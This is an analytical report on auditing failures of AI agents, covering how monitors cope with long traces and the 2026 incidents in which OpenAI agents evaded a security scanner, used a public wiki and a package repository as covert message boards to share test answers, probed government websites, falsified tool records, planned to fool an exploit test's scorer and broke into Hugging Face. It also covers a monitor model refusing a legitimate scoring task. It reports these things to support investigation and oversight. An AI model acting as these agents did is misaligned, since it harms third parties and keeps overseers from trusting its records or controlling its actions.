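
### Why explanations of the parts may not add up

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining each component does not explain the system. They imagine an investigator with a good account of every part of a failed system: a map of the pixels that mattered when it processed an image, a list of the words its language model weighted most, and a log of its tool calls.

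Explanations of individual components have no common unit, so the investigator can't compare them to decide whether a misread image or a poor choice of tool did more damage. Errors also take time to show. A misread image at step 1 might restrict the reasoning at step 3, lead to a poor choice of tool at step 5 and cause a visible failure only at step 8. An explanation of step 8 could be correct and still leave out why the run failed. And when a system serves many users at once, overlapping runs produce thousands of explanations, and it is hard to tell which ones belong to a particular failure.

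Zhu and colleagues also criticise the use of SHAP, a common method for dividing the credit for a result among its inputs. SHAP measures how much each input adds to every subset of the other inputs, then takes a weighted average. Most subsets of an agent's components do nothing, because an agent cannot make payments without an executor.

In the invented reruns, the agent split the invoice in 77.5% of runs with note 41 and 10% without it. If it could not split the invoice without all three of the planner, the executor and the payment tool, SHAP would credit the note with (77.5 − 10)/4, or about 17 percentage points, and each of the other three with about 20. The payment tool would get more credit than the note, although the note accounted for most of the splits.

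This is a problem with SHAP more than with studying a system through its parts. Removing only the note gave a clear result. SHAP would also give sensible results if the auditor applied it to the note, the approval limit and the supplier's terms, because the agent can run with any combination of the three.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that some failures cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations. They argue from how agents are built and do not test this on a working system. The conclusion seems right about the explanations that people usually collect, which leave out the connections between components. It is most convincing in three situations:

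- In a feedback loop, each retry can be a reasonable response to the last error, while the series drifts towards something nobody would have approved.
- With a shared store, one run writes a note and another reads it, and both acts look routine.
- In a split task, no component receives enough of the task to apply the rule.

Component checks can be enough if every interface passes on full provenance and every check accounts for cumulative effects. Suppose the payment tool received an invoice number with each payment and kept a running total for each invoice. The second payment of $4,200 would bring the total to $8,400, and the tool would require approval even without information about the planner. But someone would have to anticipate which total mattered. The check would also prevent the outcome without establishing whether the agent had sought it.

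### Four kinds of miss

An agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used inside the company that could work by itself for very long periods. While solving a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it tried again through steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A scanner that looked only at individual actions could not use this evidence of the model's purpose.

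One component may break a rule that was given to another, as might have happened with the purchasing agent's planner and executor. Rules can also be split between documents. OpenAI had the same long-running model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. A check that had only the contest's instructions would have approved the submission. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a later call may break a rule that the model still remembered in an earlier one.

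Memory can carry an aim from one session to another, as note 41 did. According to the law firm Steptoe, AISI found this in its own cybersecurity tests. Agents in separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files in a public GitHub repository, and later agents used them.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared place that nobody is watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this with a package repository. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026) describes another case, in which four researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a public, German-language wiki, where the agents shared answers to a timed test. A post containing a few statistics might look like ordinary note-taking in a single agent's trace, but the cheating is much easier to recognise when the posts are seen together.

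### How monitors cope with long traces

One response is to give a monitor the whole trace. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works as traces get longer. In their simulated task, an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers lengthened the traces with irrelevant email and file searches and inserted one of four kinds of violation.

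| Test | What the monitor has to do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find one detail | The agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave |
| Tracking | Connect a role to a person | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake, and the agent pays Olivia |
| Aggregation | Add up scattered payments | Instead of a prohibited transfer of $9,500, the agent makes three of $3,100 |
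| Constraints | Apply a restriction | The user allows payments only for a resort, and the agent uses money set aside for dining |

The monitor saw the agent's tool calls and their results but not its reasoning, and gave each trace a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Each bad trace had a harmless counterpart without the violation. The main measure was

suspicion gap = average score of bad traces − average score of harmless traces

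A monitor that gave bad traces 3.6 on average and harmless ones 2.0 would have a gap of 1.6. One that gave every trace a 4 would have a gap of 0, even though its scores were higher on average.

Yang and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, on traces from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. When Sonnet 4.5 judged whole traces, its gap shrank as they got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. The gap fell most sharply for retrieval and aggregation, while Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on tracking and constraints at every length. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes scored harmless traces higher than bad ones, which is the "paranoia" in the paper's title.

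Haiku 4.5 often gave no score. In the aggregation test, which closely resembles the split invoice, its refusal rate was 100% for traces of up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% for longer ones. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering.

They then divided the work between two calls. The first read the whole trace and wrote a neutral ledger of relevant facts, such as payments and recipients. The second read only the ledger and gave the score. Sonnet 4.5's gap now stayed above 1.5 in most tests, even on the longest traces, and the neutral wording prevented the refusals. But sometimes the ledger described split payments so neutrally that the second call gave them a low score. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, also gained little on the more complex tests, so the abstract's claim that the method restores calibration in every model is too strong.

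Dividing the work may not account for all of the improvement. The ledger prompts specified what to extract for each kind of violation, whereas the standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious. A company usually won't know in advance which violation to look for. The standard monitor's prompt also stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which could have made it less likely to flag some of the violations. Newer models may handle 50,000 tokens better, but real agents can produce much longer traces. The tests also did not involve several agents or sessions.

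### Counting, watching and linking

For split payments, a cumulative counter is simpler than a model that reads traces. The payment tool groups payments by a key, such as the invoice number, and adds them up:

total(key) = sum of payments with that key over the last T days

A check on total spending requires approval before a payment that would take the total over the limit. How well this works depends on how payments are grouped and the period the total covers. A daily total for each supplier would miss a second payment the next morning, while a monthly total would hold up many honest purchases. A total for each invoice would fail if the supplier agreed to issue two invoices.

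Counters cover only outcomes that someone has anticipated. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what it was doing.

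To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gave no counts or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. Some of the missed acts did little harm partly by luck. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into machines assigned to other employees, but failed. In another, it responded to some stuck programs with a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. An auditor would want to know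 what the model was trying to do, whether or not it succeeded. The user may also be a poor judge of an alert, since someone waiting for a result has a reason to let the session continue.

A monitor that follows one session can't see what agents are doing in thousands of others. In a large system, lower-level monitors can pass summaries to a higher-level one. Each summary has to include whatever the rules depend on. For payments, this means the invoice number, amount, recipient and approver, along with a pointer to the original entry. A summary such as "Paid the supplier as instructed" would give the higher-level monitor no amounts to add up. A separate program should write the summary, because an agent may leave out shortcuts it took.

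A monitor can detect aims that pass between sessions by using the log of memory reads and writes to find connected runs and review them together. If twelve runs had loaded note 41 and eleven of them had split an invoice, the pattern would be obvious even if each run looked routine. The same approach works for agents that are supposed to be isolated. Grouping their network traffic by destination would reveal that hundreds of them were visiting the same obscure page.

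Zhu and colleagues want platforms that run agents to include system-level tools as standard. They would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately it represents a model's internals. That test is sensible for a safety team, but an auditor who has to establish why an agent made a payment still needs the explanation to be accurate, because one that gets the motive wrong could still lead to a good safeguard.

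### Why a flag needs follow-up

Most of an accurate monitor's flags can be false if bad traces are rare. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 95% of bad traces and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 traces, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be true. In general,

share of flags that are true = d × b / [ d × b + f × (1 − b) ]

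where b is the share of traces that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching every bad trace would barely change the result. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

When a check flags individual steps, false alarms accumulate over long runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 87% of harmless 200-step runs.

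A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both monitors had the same error rates and their mistakes were independent, about 90% of the traces they both flagged would be bad. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the figure would be 15%. A similar model reading the same text may well repeat many of the first monitor's mistakes, so whoever follows up a flag should look for new evidence, such as the bank's records or the run that wrote a note.

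The person following up on an alert also has to ask what the flagged activity was for. On 27 June 2026, according to collusion.wiki's timeline, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to evaluations and decided not to stop the run. Tracing the traffic to its source does not establish what the agents wanted it for. The attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks later.

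### What outsiders learned from public records

The researchers who found the agents' wiki posts had no access to OpenAI's logs. The wiki was 25 years old, and people had edited it only about 20 times in the past decade. Agents began saving links there on 24 May. On 16 June they started to message one another in large numbers, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They used more than 3,700 names in all. They almost completely stopped editing on 22 June, the day after visitors from internet addresses associated with OpenAI first opened the wiki.

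According to the posts, the agents usually had five questions to look up. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, then very little time for each of the rest (65 seconds in one example). Many of them had the same questions as other agents, so answers were worth sharing. An agent that knew its next question in advance could also prepare during the break. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

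Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" are weak evidence of where the agents came from, because anyone can choose a name. But collusion.wiki found that 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, and that ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages usually visited the edited pages within minutes. The researchers inferred that the agents were running inside OpenAI, and they were right about the company. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

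The agents' purpose is harder to establish. The posts show that many agents shared answers, and there is some evidence that they adapted to obstacles. One agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages and made a backup that would take longer to disappear. But the researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They caution that the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI holds, would probably provide much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy. One agent might have known that sharing was forbidden and done it anyway, while another might have copied what earlier posts suggested was normal. The researchers also did not know whether the task was part of training or testing.

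The collection can't show how common the behaviour was, either, because agents that found the wiki and chose not to write on it left no posts. The wiki also did not save very short edits, and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

Six independent investigations identified more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used without authorisation (The Express Tribune, 2026). One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July (Fortune, 2026).

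The research lab Transluce used another public record, the scans published by urlquery.net, a free service for checking web addresses. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents and graded the evidence by confidence. Some of the activity dates to at least 6 March 2026, more than two months before the first post on the German wiki. In May and June, agents made three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government health site.

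The order of the requests is some evidence of purpose. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), the agents were working on ordinary data retrieval, and in all three cases they began looking for security weaknesses only after their requests had failed. This suggests that they tried to break in to get the data. The requests alone can't show whether the agents recognised that they were doing something unacceptable.

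Transluce found no evidence that the three attempts had exploited a weakness, but could not rule out successes elsewhere, because users with an account can keep their scans private. It linked two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. It found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information. Sometimes the operator cannot be identified from public records. For example, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a series of searches through historical newspapers that may have been an agent's work, but both the model and its operator are unknown.

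## A full audit: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The split invoice involved one agent and two payments, while the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved about 700 agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from those tests ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

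The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to anything useful. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, investigated why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

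### Seven questions and six days

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

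OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions in METR's general proposal for such investigations. Three topics from that proposal were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of improvised message boards in training, which began in May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the traces the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

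The investigators spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back when they noted gaps in the data in their drafts. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running models.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators sorted the whole collection into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 traces containing the models' raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, and a person would have needed weeks to read one of that length.

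### Rebuilding the record

A message on the board made little sense by itself. The writer's reasons were in one trace and the message's effects were in others, so the investigators had to connect them. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every context window, picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on, and summarised what each meant in context. The investigators then matched the messages written to the messages read, which let them follow an idea from one agent to the next, as the company's auditor followed note 41 back to run 2764.

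The resulting database contained about 110,000 messages, more than the agents had posted. Some were duplicates, and others were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

The investigators estimated the missing times of individual actions from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a command's output. They used these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, each step would count as 30 seconds.

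To test the method, they hid one fixed point at a time and estimated its time from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because fixed points tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, one estimate was off by about nine hours. An error that large could affect conclusions about which agent had an idea first. Three agents seem to have falsified tool records before the agent whose method spread through the board did, but METR could not rule out a timing error.

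The coverage check with 100 random messages had the greatest effect on the investigation. When the investigators first ran it, they had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that those traces contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 traces, some of which were already in the first set.

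With the enlarged set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that posted them. They identified only the likely source of another six and could not trace the last one. They concluded that agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although the recorded share was somewhat lower because of gaps in the traces. Finding 93 exact matches in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 97%.

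The check does not cover agents that never posted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the dataset contained only those that had interacted with the board, so it cannot show how many others had the chance to join but ignored it.

### How the purpose spread

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in the package repository that all the agents shared. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. About 1,200 agents had used this message board by the end of 13 July.

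About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a dossier of findings and unfinished projects. METR's report calls this successor PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

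An auditor who read only one recipient's trace might find a request to investigate a technical detail, with no sign of the plan it served. The agents planned to make the test's automated scorer accept solutions they had not obtained properly. Different groups of them worked on substituting easier target programs, falsifying the record and interfering with the scoring.

Findings on the board also outlasted the runs that produced them. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could destroy their own chance of passing, and other agents used the results. Some agents left programs running that reported on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. When one agent lost recent memory in a container reset, the board, like Otto's notebook, still held information that its writer had lost. The agent later came across its own messages there and did not remember writing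 them.

The board also influenced agents running on another unreleased model. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, these agents found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the repository.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the research into cheating. PHASEONE10841 had seen a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records of other runs, and asked whether anyone had access. Another agent found working credentials on 10 July and, early the next morning, discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. PHASEONE[big] contributed some assignments but was not one of the main coordinators.

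### The false belief behind the conduct

The agents spent days on ambitious schemes to deceive the scorer, which seems pointless at first. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. In OpenAI's version of the test, an agent could have submitted that flag and received full marks.

The agents believed that a model would read each trace and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They could reasonably infer this from the test's published paper, and they were also told in their instructions that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI had not implemented the check. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned" because it thought the model would find the flag in its trace.

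Given the agents' false belief about the scoring rules, the attack and the falsified tool records can both be explained as ways to pass the test. An auditor who assumed that the agents knew the real rules would have had to look for another goal behind the attack, such as wanting control of Hugging Face for its own sake, and the falsified records would have looked like an attempt to hide from people. Smith and colleagues' point that observers have to infer beliefs and goals together applies here, except that the raw reasoning supplied much of the missing information about beliefs.

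The belief also helps to explain why the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full trace could have read that too. METR is not sure of the reason, but one suggestion is that OpenAI avoids training on reasoning, so the models may have learned that scorers ignore it.

Some agents held other beliefs that were probably wrong, such as that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they were attacking. The investigators could not determine whether the agents had good grounds for this belief. None of these mistakes made the attack permissible under the agents' own understanding of the task, but they do change the likely explanation of why the agents wanted access.

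### The motives in the traces

The investigators had analysis agents examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. Each of the 100 could receive several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
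| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, and the average agent had between three and four labels. An analysis agent also estimated each agent's primary motive. It chose understanding or accessing the scorer for around 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other runs' records for roughly 30%. METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want another run's record to learn how the scorer had treated that run. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

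Many agents had no specific plan for what they would find. JAN183411, which became an important coordinator, reasoned that other runs' logs might contain new ideas and that it had enough budget to help others. The count of 21 agents labelled as helping peers probably understates the group's influence, because agents often joined an active project without much deliberation about whether it would help them, and decisions made that easily may leave little trace in their reasoning.

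Some agents considered the ethics, but ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of all the roughly 1,300 traces for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, three to six of them real examples. None of those agents went on to alert anyone. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to reach a person, though they did not look for one. Others reported problems to the message board instead. The search may have missed cases, but it suggests that the agents seldom considered in writing whether to tell a person.

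### Grading the findings

The evidence varies considerably across the five grades of claim.

1. *The act occurred.* This is very well supported. OpenAI found credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one particular flaw in the target program. The figure of 700 participants is less certain than the attack itself, because it comes from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol.

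2. *The acting agents had the information that they were breaking a rule.* There is strong evidence for many of them. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that had concluded it was an intended part of it. But this analysis covered only 10 to 30 traces, so it cannot establish what each of the 700 knew. Some may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

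3. *The outcome was a reason for the act.* The evidence is good that agents broke in partly to learn about the scorer. It appears in their reasoning and fits the projects they were already pursuing. PHASEONE[big] also seemed to lose interest once its searches found no connection to the test's target programs, although its trace ended soon afterwards. Nobody tested whether agents would have stayed away from Hugging Face if they already had the information. The evidence that they meant to deceive people is weaker and comes mainly from a few innocuous descriptions attached to malicious uploads.

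4. *The aim recurs in other situations.* METR's investigation offers partial support, because agents with many different tasks pursued the same aim by several routes. Evidence from other settings has to come from elsewhere, such as the public-wiki posts and OpenAI's review of training. The aim may also depend on being stuck. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

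5. *The components jointly pursued the outcome.* This is well supported for the effort to fool the scorer. Agents divided up the work and replaced one another. When the owner of one shared file disappeared, for example, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. The attack on Hugging Face looks less like a collective decision, since hundreds of agents joined after others had succeeded.

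The group could also restrain its members. One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. But in another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky proposal.

The agents' sacrifices are weaker evidence of a shared purpose than they appear. KAM1196A agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, partly because it believed it was poisoned and had little to lose. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind to observe the scorer later deleted its own because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. So agents would put their own tasks at some risk to help the group, but at least some considered their own chances of success when deciding.

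### Analysis by a model that took part

The investigators produced more than a thousand pages of analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They checked what they could by hand, but often had to trust the model's work. Greenblatt described the AI analysis as "often missing key details" and sometimes wrong or overconfident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR had reported similar problems with AI agents' judgement in its *Frontier Risk Report* that May.

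Some of the analysis agents' errors were ordinary. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. The investigators took some time to notice these errors.

Bias is harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the submission a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

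This kind of error would probably affect claims about intention most. A model that accepts an agent's excuses can make deliberate deception look like routine work, whereas a model that misses a file leaves a gap in the timeline. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, though the investigators noticed no lies. Repeating a sample of the work with an unrelated model, or having people label some traces without seeing the first results, would have helped measure the bias.

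Results also depended on how the investigators worded their searches. The final search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed interest in falsifying their traces, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50%. A general search for deception missed the falsified tool records. The investigators found them only on their third visit, after following up on that search and running another designed specifically to find such records.

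### Traces that the agents had altered

At least 96 traces, about 7% of the total, contained tool records that an agent had successfully falsified. These records showed a command or result that differed from what had really happened. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case.

Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test, with preparations visible in the trace. They found no agent that had used the technique extensively or successfully removed earlier entries, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. METR's best argument against undetected falsification is that the gap between crude tests and invisible tampering is large, so the investigators should have found attempts of intermediate quality.

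This does not make the other 93% of traces unreliable, or even most of what the 96 contain. The agents' reasoning remained available, and it often described the falsification as it happened. An auditor should still look for outside confirmation of any important action that appears only in a tool record, especially if it was recorded after the technique began to spread on 9 July. For example, an auditor can check a download against Hugging Face's own logs.

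OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found false outputs in the traces that OpenAI had provided. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a record separate from those traces, but neither report explains the difference.

### The missing reruns

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution after an attack on another company, but it meant the investigators could not run their best test of motive.

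In a rerun, telling an agent that the scorer checked only the flag would have tested the false belief. Removing the other agents' messages would have tested the group's influence, and assigning a solvable task would have shown how much of the agent's behavior depended on being stuck. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but results from that model might not apply to the one that drove the attack.

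OpenAI later tested whether models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial products reduced the rate of compromise by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI does not say which models it tested. Because it changed the instructions and software together, the results do not show which mattered. They also do not show what the agents in July were trying to do.

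### The dispute over independence

Some critics say the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also provided the computing credits and could decline to invite outsiders next time. The critics argue that no other industry would call this independent, and some want AI companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that aviation accident investigators have.

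The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The rest are paraphrases, some marked as uncertain. This limits readers' ability to check how the investigators interpreted an agent's reasons.

METR replies that it accepted no payment apart from the credits, and it stands by its substantive conclusions. Its report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. But the investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

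That admission supports the critics' concern about emphasis and tone. It does less damage to the factual findings, partly because the investigators could check the board and the traces against each other. If OpenAI had withheld many relevant traces, the investigators should have found many messages on the board with no matching trace. They did find such messages on their second visit and reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied the missing traces. This check is limited because OpenAI provided both sources, and it cannot reveal anything about events outside the agreed dates.

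The most serious restriction was probably on which questions the investigation covered. The investigators had enough evidence to describe what happened in one week of July, but the scope excluded whether the agents would do something similar or worse elsewhere, which is more important for safety.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. Readers therefore have to take the report's descriptions of motive largely on trust.

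OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test, whereas METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. This disagreement is smaller than it looks because the motive labels overlap. It still matters for prevention, because keeping solutions away from the agents would do little to stop those that already had the flag and wanted to know whether they could safely submit it.

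OpenAI's report adds evidence about training, which METR could not investigate. In one training task, an agent had to reproduce a software library it was not supposed to see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also increased in one run. Agents in training had occasionally used improvised channels to communicate, and OpenAI believes this developed from training with an official tool for collaboration.

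These findings make it more plausible that the agents brought a tendency to the test, in addition to whatever they picked up from the board. But they are still correlations from OpenAI's own review of its models' reasoning, and nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the behaviour earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The alert of 27 June was another chance. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents'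 communication was.

OpenAI had previously focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on coding agents used inside the company than on research tests like these. It claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because agents wrote openly about cheating and the board. But OpenAI designed the current system after learning what to look for, and gives no false-alarm rate with its claim.

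Fortune takes Greenblatt's criticism of the AI analysis as a reason to doubt this kind of monitoring. The criticism is relevant but concerns a harder task. The analysis agents had to reconstruct a week of activity by hundreds of agents and explain their motives, while a monitor only has to recognise that an agent is discussing a break-in. A model that is unreliable at the analysis could still be good enough for monitoring.

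For an earlier alert to help, people would also have had to respond differently than they did in June, when they received an alert, identified the test that triggered it and did not stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
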